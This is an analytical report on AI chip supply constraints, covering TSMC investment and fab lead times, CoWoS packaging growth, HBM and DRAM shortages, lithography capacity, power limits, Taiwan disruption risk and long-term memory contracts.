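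Shortages make orders an even less reliable guide to demand. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that customers respond to long lead times by hoarding chips and ordering twice what they need. Customers then cancel orders when supply improves. Chip makers have little information about the final demand behind those orders. If they guess wrong, according to Bajarin, they may own fabs they can't use seven or eight years later.

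TSMC also keeps its investment in line with its sales. Its capex was about a third of its revenue in 2025, and its 2026 budget is 34% to 36% of expected revenue. In April the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that if TSMC did its job right, revenue would keep growing faster than capex. This suggests that TSMC doesn't want to build far ahead of demand. Each dollar of capex also adds less capacity than it used to, because a given number of wafers per month costs substantially more to set up at 2 nanometers than at 3.

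TSMC may not manage to spend its whole 2026 budget in 2026. It kept its capital spending guidance in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). But it had spent only $40.6 billion in the first nine months, and no more than $15.7 billion in any quarter. To reach even the lower end of its guidance, it would have to spend more than $19 billion in the last quarter. That is possible because payments for tools can bunch up, but a shortfall could be an early sign that equipment or buildings are behind schedule.

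Wei expected the 2026 spending to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Most of the new supply should come in 2028 and 2029. By the same reasoning, the flat budgets of 2023 and 2024 are part of why chips are scarce now, and money spent on new fabs today will add little supply before 2029. The capacity from the larger budgets could also arrive just as demand weakens, which is how the cobweb model produces a bust.

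### What existing fabs can add

Until the new fabs open, TSMC has to increase output from its existing ones. It is converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production and using spare capacity in one process for another. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3-nanometer lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some production steps to other fabs.

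TSMC's revenue forecasts give a rough idea of how much such measures can achieve. In January 2026 the company expected sales to grow by close to 30% that year. By October it expected 44%, Focus Taiwan reported. That is about 11% more revenue than it forecast in January. Fabs that TSMC decided on during those nine months cannot explain the difference, because none of them could have opened yet.

Even 11% probably overstates the extra output. Some of that 11% may come from higher prices or a shift toward more expensive products, and Wei admits that TSMC's forecasts tend to be conservative. An extra tenth is useful in a shortage, but new AI compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so most of that growth has to come from better chips and from wafers that used to go to other buyers.

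### Do longer lead times slow growth?

Edelman and Ho used lead times to predict a slowdown in AI compute growth. Their argument starts with investors, who don't know what a much larger AI system will earn. The second phase of Colossus, a data center that the AI company xAI built in Tennessee, already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousand times as much compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold each time, and to check the returns before paying for the next step.

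Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger sums run into slower kinds of construction. A small lab can rent chips within days. A very large one needs new power plants and, eventually, new fabs. The table gives their estimates, with investment in real dollars:

| Main constraint | Compute investment by one lab | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
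| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These entries are rough. Meta's Hyperion data center, for example, should take four to five years, well above the range for its class. Edelman and Ho chose a low value for that class because builders can work on different parts of a large site at the same time.

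The paper's simple rule, derived from the table, is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A straight line through the middle of each range gives the same result. But the top step, from $30 billion to $300 billion, adds two to three years, because a lab that size needs new fabs.

Edelman and Ho then applied the rule to OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the 67-fold growth needed to reach $1 trillion would take a little over five years, until about 2030. With the longer lead times, they estimated that OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in about 2035. The dollar value of its compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year on average over the decade, a marked slowdown from 2.2-fold. They added that labs could keep raising the compute used for training fivefold a year for another year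 or two by giving training a larger share of their total compute.

A long lead time does not by itself reduce growth. If a buyer orders 50% more each year and every order arrives three years later, deliveries also grow by 50% a year. Growth slows while the lead time is getting longer, and it slows much more if buyers wait to see the results of each expansion before ordering the next.

In the OpenAI example, 67-fold growth is 1.8 tenfold steps, so the rule adds 1.8 years to the lead time. If investors ordered ahead without waiting, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in 2032 or 2033. It would arrive in 2035 only if the delays accumulated from one step to the next. Slower construction would then account for about two of the five years of delay, and investors' hesitation for the other three.

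Edelman and Ho concede that investors might not have to wait for each deployment. With better benchmarks, or reliable rules for how much economic value a larger model adds, they could know earlier what to expect. Revenue from existing models can also give them some of this information. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026 alone, and would have added more with more compute. TSMC raised its 2026 budget in July, before new fabs it had started in 2025 could deliver, and by October it had nearly 20 plants under construction.

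But TSMC did wait for about two years at the start of the boom, and Wei's refusal to give dates for the new Arizona fabs is also a way of waiting. Investors seem to order ahead while the signals are good and hold back when they are not, so their behavior is less orderly than the argument assumes.

Builders can also shorten some lead times. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take up to two years. Edelman and Ho say enough money and political will, or, later, robots and AI-designed projects, could speed up other construction. But Colossus was a data center, and xAI filled it with chips from existing fabs. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that fab lead times can't be shortened nearly as much. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has since announced his own fab project, Terafab, which may show whether an outsider can build one faster. Asked about it in April,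 Wei repeated his figures for construction and ramp-up and said there were no shortcuts. By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, according to 张.

Edelman and Ho estimate that their rule could be off by about a factor of two. They write that each tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight, although their main estimate is a year. If the total delay were half as long, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in 2032 or 2033.

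The table also considers only one lab. Because all labs and cloud companies share the same fabs, the longest lead time in the table already applies, years before any single lab would have reached it alone. According to the table, a lab needs new fabs when its compute is worth $300 billion, and OpenAI's was worth about a twentieth of that in 2025. But the capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had doubled in two years to roughly $600 billion a year, by Bajarin's count in Tom's Hardware, and TSMC was already building new fabs to serve them.

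Spending data have not yet settled the question. A doubling in two years means 1.4-fold growth a year, and Epoch AI estimates that hyperscaler capex is growing about 1.7-fold a year. Both rates are closer to the delayed path's average of 1.5-fold than to OpenAI's 2.2-fold. But both describe the whole market, and one lab can outgrow the market by taking a larger share of it. They also include spending from before Edelman and Ho published their forecast, so they can't show whether growth has slowed since.

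## Which part of chip supply limits AI now, and how far can it expand?

In 2025, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the output of AI chips. Processor wafers also became scarce in 2026, when most designers moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer process at about the same time. TSMC is expanding its CoWoS packaging capacity quickly, but its reported plans imply slower growth in that capacity in 2027 and 2028.

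### What AI chips used in 2025

In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each part went into AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In 2025 these chips used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity and more than 90% of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers, meaning those made on 3- to 5-nanometer processes.

Companies don't publish these shares, so the researchers estimated use and supply separately. To estimate use, they added Nvidia's and AMD's chip inventories to the number of chips each designer sold. They then calculated the parts those chips required by estimating, for each chip model, how many dies fit on a wafer, what fraction of the dies work, how many packages fit on a CoWoS wafer and how much HBM each package holds.

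The supply of processor wafers is estimated by dividing TSMC's revenue for each process by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, so scaling its output up slightly gives the world total of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The HBM estimate uses Micron's market-size figures, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The CoWoS estimate is the sum of analysts' monthly capacity figures, about 600,000 wafers for the period.

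TSMC makes a processor die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Chips shipped in 2025 therefore used wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. AI's shares are calculated using output from these earlier periods, because supply was growing so fast that dividing by the calendar year's output would have made the shares look too small.

Epoch AI used Monte Carlo simulation, giving each uncertain input a range and a most likely value, then repeatedly drawing random values from those ranges and recalculating the shares. The results can be checked for consistency, because AI chips can't use more parts than the world makes. In the 10,000 draws behind the quarterly data, estimated use in 2025 exceeded supply about 5% of the time for HBM and almost never for CoWoS. Estimates for single quarters are less reliable. In the last quarter of 2024,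 about 38% of HBM seems to have gone to someone other than the four designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of US export controls.

CoWoS serves mainly AI chips, which would take up most of the lines even in a glut, so a 90% share doesn't prove a shortage. Prices are better evidence, and TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% increase for CoWoS (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). The designers could also have afforded more parts. Epoch AI puts the cost of making all their chips in 2025 at about $53 billion, roughly half of what Nvidia alone had earned from AI hardware and services in the previous fiscal year.

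The shares are more useful for showing where extra supply can come from. Hardly anyone outside AI uses CoWoS or HBM, so more of either requires new production lines, but AI companies can still get more processor wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used about 400,000 processor wafers and at least 540,000 packaging wafers in 2025. They need more packaging wafers because the interposer has to hold the memory stacks as well as the processor. At that ratio, the packaging lines TSMC expects to have at the end of 2026 would need about 1.15 million processor wafers a year, nearly three times what AI chips used in 2025.

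### The shortage of 3-nanometer wafers

AI chips concentrated this extra demand on TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Nvidia moved from 4 nanometers for Blackwell to 3 nanometers for Rubin. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 also moved to 3 nanometers, and AMD had moved earlier. Chiam and colleagues, who described this convergence in March 2026, add that the ordinary processors and network chips in the same racks as the AI chips also use 3 nanometers.

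Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI products would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, because they cover a single process and include the processors and network chips. The change is still large, given that Apple alone took about 90% of 3-nanometer output in 2023.

TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its planned peak. According to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*, the company is making an exception for 3 nanometers by upgrading existing plants and building new ones. Even so, TSMC's Wei expects shortages to last into 2027 and beyond.

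Packaging may no longer be the tightest part of chip supply. In March Chiam and colleagues judged that the CoWoS shortage was easing, partly because TSMC can send work to outside packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor. But in July TSMC's Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). He also said that the shortage of advanced wafers was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*, 2026). By September 3-nanometer wafers, 2-nanometer wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026).

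These accounts can both be right. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its packaging with the wafer shortage in mind, since a packaging line without processors would sit idle. If TSMC keeps wafer and packaging capacity roughly in balance, both can be short at once, and expanding only one produces few extra chips. Its CoWoS plans are therefore also a clue to how many AI processors it expects to make.

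### How fast is packaging growing?

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 are rounded midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI used. Those for 2026 and 2027 come from equipment makers, cited in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The 2028 figure is a reported plan from 高 (2026), *AI封裝需求爆棚！台積電CoWoS產能傳2028年翻倍 月產能衝26萬片*.

| Year | CoWoS wafers a month at year's end | Growth | Average over the year | Growth |
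|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15,000 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 37,000 | 2.5× | 26,000 | – |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 1.9× | 53,500 | 2.1× |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9× | 100,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 (plan) | 200,000 | 1.5× | 165,000 | 1.7× |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | 1.3× | 230,000 | 1.4× |

Average capacity for a year is the midpoint between two consecutive year-end figures. It tracks chip sales better than the year-end figure does, because a line that opens in December makes few chips until the following year. Its growth also slows later than that of the year-end figure.

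AI compute grows faster than the supply of wafers because each wafer carries more computing power than before. In the third quarter of 2025, chip designers sold 2.9 times as much AI compute as a year earlier. CoWoS capacity eight weeks before those sales, interpolated linearly between year-end figures, had grown about 2.1-fold over the same period. Each packaging wafer therefore carried about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before.

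If compute per wafer kept rising 1.4-fold a year, new capacity would grow about 2.6-fold in 2026, 2.3-fold in 2027 and 2-fold in 2028, which would be a slowdown but far from a stall. The 1.4-fold figure is shaky because it comes from a single year, when Nvidia was switching to the much more powerful Blackwell. Compute per wafer could rise less in a year without a new chip generation.

The plans may also be too low. The target that equipment makers heard for the end of 2026 rose from 110,000 wafers a month to more than 130,000. They regard 200,000 as the minimum for 2027, and optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year, which would reach the 2028 figure a year early.

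TSMC's packaging capacity can end up well above its plans. In 2024 the company intended to expand it by 60% a year through 2026, from the 34,000 wafers a month then expected for the end of 2024 to about 87,000 at the end of 2026. The likely figure for the end of 2026 is now 50% higher. If TSMC beat its 2028 plan by the same margin, it would reach about 390,000 wafers a month. Capacity would then grow 1.7-fold a year from 2026 to 2028, which would remove most of the slowdown in the table.

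TSMC may not be able to repeat this, because it can no longer count on enough processor wafers to fill extra packaging lines, as it could in 2024. Most of the wafers from its larger budgets should arrive in 2028 and 2029. Late tool deliveries could also slow expansion. In July 2026 TSMC had not yet divided its orders among equipment makers, and Chen reported that suppliers feared delivering late.

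Other packagers could add to TSMC's packaging capacity. Intel's EMIB-T connects processor and memory through small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. According to 高, it could supply the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Adding this supply to TSMC's planned capacity would raise growth in 2028 from 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold. However, EMIB-T suits the custom chips of companies such as Google and Amazon better than the most powerful GPUs, and switching takes time. In *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, a commentary on TSMC's packaging business, 黃 (2026) estimates that testing a design with another packager and moving it into mass production takes at least two to three years.

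TSMC could also use more of the material it packages chips on. Packages are square and wafers are round, so much of the wafer's edge is wasted, especially as packages get bigger. 黃 puts the usable share of the area at about 45%. TSMC plans to switch to square panels, initially 310 millimeters on a side, which would raise the share to more than 80%. By these figures, a panel would have about 2.4 times as much usable area as a wafer. But the first panels aren't due until 2028. In July 2026, Wei said that TSMC's alternative packaging methods needed about another year to mature before mass production, according to CNA's *台積電：正開發其他先進封裝方案 再1年左右成熟才可量產* (2026).

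Larger packages make the wafer counts harder to interpret. Today's largest packages cover about 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose in one shot, and 黃 expects this to reach 14 times by 2029. Fewer of the larger packages will fit on a wafer, but each will hold more processors and memory. A forecast that counts packages could therefore show a slowdown even if growth in computing power isn't slowing.

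### Lithography machines and engineers

After 2028, the supply of AI processors depends more on how fast the whole industry can add advanced fabs, which need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML can build around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to raise that by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and is studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring it to about 110.

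These numbers could still rise. ASML said on its July earnings call that the planned increases needed no new cleanrooms and that it would look for further increases if demand kept rising (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Demand seems to have kept rising, since a later entry in Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* describes AI-led demand in the third quarter of 2026 as greater than the capacity ASML had planned for 2027 and 2028.

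A 30% rise in EUV machine sales won't necessarily give 30% more processor wafers. The machines run for years, so most wafers in 2028 will come from machines that ASML sold earlier, and upgrades can increase their output. Memory makers also compete for new machines, and each new generation of DRAM needs more EUV steps.

Past growth in advanced chips was much slower than 30%. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by someone who spent more than three years building AI systems for fabs, puts it at 14% a year for chips finer than 7 nanometers. The essay estimates that even artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most human work, would raise this only to 17% or 18%, which its author calls a guess, because so much of the time goes into physical construction and production. ASML's plans suggest that growth will exceed 14% over the next few years, but AI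 compute has been growing far faster than either rate.

People may be harder to add than machines. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists what a buyer would have to wait for as a chip order gets larger:

- For about 100,000 chips, Nvidia needs months to years to get more capacity from TSMC.
- Ten million require new fabs and new tools, which take three to five years.
- For a billion, the world would first have to train more engineers and technicians, and expand everything from fab construction companies to the extraction of neon, a gas used in chipmaking.

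The industry passed ten million H100-equivalents before the end of 2025 without waiting for new fabs, because AI had used so little of the existing fabs' capacity. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, total sales will pass a billion H100-equivalents in about 2030. That will take far fewer than a billion physical chips, since each will be more powerful than an H100, so a shortage of engineers might come after 2030.

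Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025), in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, also see skilled people as the main limit. They find that manufacturing capacity is unlikely to let AI chips perform more than 10^36 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total by 2034.

The limit is too high to support a prediction that growth will stop. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, or 6 × 10^22 a year, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do a little over 10^30 a year. If that stock grew 2.5-fold every year until the end of 2034, it would do about 5 × 10^33 operations over those nine years, or one two-hundredth of the limit. The stock would have to grow almost fivefold a year to reach it.

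Negele and colleagues' limit makes an explosive expansion of chipmaking, which some scenarios for very powerful AI require, less likely. Nine more years of growth at the current pace would stay well under that limit, but may not be feasible, because shortages of machines, money or memory could slow growth long before a shortage of engineers does.

### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the largest AI training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It compared four possible limits: power, chips, training data and delays inside the computation. It expected power to limit growth first and chips second. Power would allow a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Chips would allow about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30.

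The median forecast was that chip supply would allow a single training run to use 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. Although 2030 is still several years off, many of the forecast's assumptions about supply can already be compared with events.

| | Forecast in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI chip production | 30% to 100% a year, in line with CoWoS | CoWoS capacity grew about 90% in 2025 and again in 2026 |
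| CoWoS at the end of 2026 | 87,000 wafers a month under TSMC's plan | About 130,000 |
| AI's share of leading-edge wafers | About 20% | About 12% of 3- to 5-nanometer wafers in 2025, then most of the 3-nanometer output in 2026 |
| Main limits on chip output | Packaging and HBM | Packaging and HBM, joined by 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 |

The researchers were right about packaging and HBM for about two years, and growth in packaging was near the top of their range. They were less accurate about wafers, which they didn't expect to be the main limit. They called it plausible that Nvidia would outbid Apple and Qualcomm for TSMC's best lines, which is close to what happened in 2026, but they left this out of their main projection.

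Total compute also grew faster than the fourfold trend required. They calculated that a single lab would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030 to continue that trend, so the world would need about 100 million if one lab could get a fifth of them. At 2.5-fold growth a year, total sales pass 100 million in 2027. The calculation was too cautious, and forecasters who expect chip supply to slow growth soon should take that into account.

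### Could power run out first?

The 2024 study was about training runs in 2030, so the chip shortage of 2026 doesn't refute its claim that power would be the first constraint. But its estimates of power supply were deliberately conservative. It projected that AI data centers in the United States would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030.

A rough calculation suggests that growth has been much faster. Epoch AI assumed that each H100 draws 1,700 watts at peak, including cooling and the rest of the server. At that rate, the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents probably running worldwide at the end of 2025 would need 20 to 27 gigawatts. The true figure is lower because newer chips do more computation per watt, and some of the chips are outside the United States. Even so, a large part of the expansion expected by 2030 seems to have happened within two years.

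Chiam and colleagues wrote that by March 2026 chips had replaced earlier bottlenecks, such as data center power, and that hyperscalers would spend even more if they could get the chips. Chips became the bottleneck partly because builders can usually finish a data center or a power plant sooner than TSMC can open a fab and bring it to full output.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that energy will probably not stop compute growth this decade, and that chip production is unlikely to prevent the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030 if investment continues. But part of its reasoning is that the biggest AI companies can take a larger share of the world's chips, so the largest models could keep growing even if total new capacity slowed. The report's estimate of that share, 10% to 40% for a single company, is the same as in Epoch AI's 2024 study,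 so the two are not fully independent.

Power could become the tighter limit again if chip supply grows quickly. Epoch AI found that AI chips' computing performance per watt had improved about 1.28-fold a year since 2010. If the computing capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold annually, the power needed to run each year's new chips almost doubles annually. After three years, a year's new chips would need more than seven times as much power as a year's new chips do now. A slowdown in chip production would ease this problem.

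### If Taiwanese production stopped

All these estimates assume that TSMC's plants in Taiwan keep running. A war, a blockade or a large earthquake could stop them. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips and controls nearly all CoWoS capacity. Even the advanced chips it makes in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging, as 高 notes.

Epoch AI puts the lag between packaging and shipment at about eight weeks, so deliveries could continue for that long if the packaged chips had already left Taiwan. Designers could also sell stock held outside Taiwan. After that, new capacity would fall close to zero outside China, where Huawei has its own suppliers.

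Replacing the lost output would take years. Intel's EMIB-T lines should have at most a tenth of TSMC's planned packaging capacity in 2027, and many designs would need changes before Intel could package them. Samsung and Intel also make some advanced processors, but a customer can't simply move a TSMC design to their fabs. A new fab usually takes three to five years, and it could take longer if every chip company in the world were ordering the same tools.

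AI services would continue because installed chips would keep working. But the stock of chips would stay about the same size, and shrink once old chips began to fail, whereas in an ordinary stall, with flat sales, it would grow 2.8-fold in three years.

TSMC is slowly reducing this risk. It plans to package chips in Arizona as well as make them there. But until the packaging lines open, making more wafers in Arizona would not protect the supply of finished AI chips.

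## Is the memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 another ordinary cycle?

The memory shortage that now limits AI chips began much like earlier ones, with a jump in demand soon after a bust. But this time buyers have signed contracts for up to five years and paid partly in advance. These contracts will probably slow the next fall in memory prices, but the fall could still be deep. Most of the new fabs that could cause a deep fall should start production in 2028.

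### Five times the revenue

DRAM makers sold nearly $200 billion of memory in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, according to the research firm Counterpoint (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). TrendForce, another research firm, estimated sales at $192.6 billion (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026), up from $41.4 billion a year earlier (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*).

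The 369% and the 4% rise in shipments that news reports often put next to it cover different periods. The 4% is growth since the previous quarter (钛媒体, *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元*, 2026). Revenue rose 24.5% over the same quarter, so the average price must have risen by about 20%. For flash memory, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue grew by around 400% over a full year and the number of bits sold by 14%, so the average price more than quadrupled.

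The contract price of a common DRAM chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or $3 per gigabit, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average for all DRAM was $1.90 per gigabit, so many buyers must have paid far less than that contract price. Even $1.90 is nearly double the price of server memory at the peak of the 2018 boom, although the two measures are not quite the same.

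Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reached 87% in the quarter that ended in early September. At that margin, memory that costs $13 to make sells for $100. If prices halved and costs stayed the same, the margin would still be 74%.

DDR and LPDDR memory have replaced HBM as the main source of growth. HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, but revenue from DDR, which is used in servers and PCs, grew by 500%, and revenue from LPDDR, a low-power type used in phones and some AI servers, grew by almost 400%. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which need more ordinary processors (CPUs) alongside the AI chips. Cloud companies used to install one CPU for every four AI chips and now install one for every two. Each CPU in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks also has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as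 in the previous generation.

### Why output has barely grown

In AllMind AI's transcript of a June 2026 Micron call, *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*, a speaker gave three reasons why supply was growing slowly. Each new generation of DRAM increases the bits per wafer by less than earlier generations did, HBM takes up more of the wafers, and extra wafer capacity requires fabs on new sites. Moomoo's summary of Micron's results call also lists slow permits and a shortage of skilled workers. After the cuts of 2023, memory makers had few new fabs on the way when demand returned. By the second quarter of 2026, their inventories were at historic lows, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

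HBM reduces the total supply of bits even when every line is running. One gigabyte of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous set of notes on Micron's public statements. These notes are a weak source, though the speaker on Micron's call described the same effect but gave no ratio.

Suppose a maker has 100 wafers and raises the number it uses for HBM from 10 to 20. If an HBM wafer yields a third as many bits as an ordinary DRAM wafer, the maker's total output falls 7%, from the equivalent of 93.3 ordinary wafers to 86.7. To keep total output level, it would need finer circuits that fit about 8% more bits on every wafer.

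The same ratio gives makers a reason to limit HBM. To match the revenue per wafer of DRAM at $1.90 a gigabit, HBM would have to sell for $5.70. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to sell for between $3 and $5.50 in 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). This comparison is rough because the $1.90 average includes some HBM. But Micron also expects higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the gap in profitability with ordinary DRAM (박, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, 2026). HBM buyers therefore have to outbid server makers for the same wafers, and AI data centers need both kinds of memory.

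The shortage may get worse before it improves. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Total output is unlikely to fall that much while every production line is running at full capacity, so Han's sources may mean the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements.

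### What expensive memory does to AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The rest went to the processor die, the packaging and smaller parts such as the board. If the errors in the cost estimates all push memory's share the same way, the 2025 figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. The share rose partly because newer chips carry more memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in the older H200.

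Take a chip with $10,000 of components, a round number chosen for illustration, that sells for $37,000, about the price of a Blackwell B200. Memory accounts for $6,300 of the cost. If memory prices rise by 50%, the components cost $13,150, or 31.5% more. The effect on buyers depends on what the designer does with the increase:

| Designer's choice | New price | Increase | Chips for the same budget |
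|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on only the extra cost | $40,150 | 8.5% | 8% fewer |
| Keep the same percentage margin | $48,655 | 31.5% | 24% fewer |

SemiAnalysis expected B200 prices to rise by up to 20% during 2026, largely because of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). That increase is about halfway between the two cases.

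If chips otherwise keep improving at the recent pace of 1.49-fold a year, a 50% rise in memory prices would slow that year's growth in price-performance to between 1.13-fold and 1.37-fold. With spending on chips growing 1.7-fold, growth in new capacity would slow from 2.5-fold to between 1.9-fold and 2.3-fold, but it would not stall.

Most of this increase has yet to reach HBM. Average HBM prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026), because the older HBM3E got cheaper and HBM4 was late. Micron has now sold most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices. The cost of making AI chips should therefore rise more in 2027 than in 2026, even if DRAM prices stop climbing.

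Data centers also need memory outside the AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2026 that memory would take about 30% of hyperscaler capex that year, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024. By August, TrendForce expected DRAM and flash to take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026). The estimates may differ partly because the two firms define capex and memory differently, but memory prices also rose steeply between April and August.

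TrendForce also expected total capex to grow by 50% in 2027. If the cloud companies spend $100 in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else, including processors, buildings and power. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 (68%) going to memory and $48 to everything else, a 9% fall in non-memory spending. That doesn't fit well with TSMC's expectation that processor wafers will stay in short supply through 2027, so the 68% is probably too high. But even a much smaller rise in memory's share means that capex is growing faster than the compute it pays for.

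Memory prices also affect chip designers unequally. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than hyperscalers and other buyers do. AMD doesn't get such low prices, and its AI chips generally carry more memory than Nvidia's.

### What the new contracts bind buyers to

Earlier long-term agreements between memory makers and buyers were weak. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that they lasted only 12 months and were in effect handshakes that could not force anyone to buy, according to 박's *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (2026). When the market weakened, buyers pushed for lower prices and took less memory, according to 华尔街见闻's *详解存储长协* (2026).

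Most of the new agreements last five years. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung's are extended by a year every year, so about five years always remain. Micron's contracts are take-or-pay, meaning customers must pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take it. According to Mehrotra, the contracts contain no exit clause.

By September 2026 the two Korean makers had committed about 70% of their capacity to long-term agreements and Micron about 60%, according to supply chain sources in Han (2026), *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*. Micron's own figures were lower, with its first 16 agreements covering about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its flash, as tbreak reports. Micron has since signed ten more, and the minimum value of all its agreements has risen from about $100 billion to $150 billion. If volume grew in proportion to that value, the agreements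 now cover about 30% of its DRAM. The 60% estimate may be higher because it includes shorter contracts, such as annual ones for HBM.

The agreements fix volumes much more firmly than prices. Makers and buyers renegotiate prices every year or half-year, within limits that differ by maker:

| Maker | Limits on price | Money in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Price floor for standard products; prices can fall by at most 5% a quarter | Prepayments, about a quarter of them received by August 2026 |
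| SK hynix | Vary by customer; reportedly no ceiling | Deposits vary by customer |
| Micron | A floor and a ceiling in most agreements | $32 billion, mostly in cash |

The 5% figure for Samsung's limit on quarterly price falls comes from a Goldman Sachs comparison that 华尔街见闻 cites. The average DRAM price fell 47% in 2019, and under this limit a fall that large would take more than three years.

Micron's price floors, whatever their exact level, could guarantee it excellent profits and still allow prices to fall by more than half. Mehrotra said that the gross margin at the floor price is far higher than at the peak of any past cycle. But if memory that costs $13 to make now sells for $100, a price of $37 would still give a margin of 65%.

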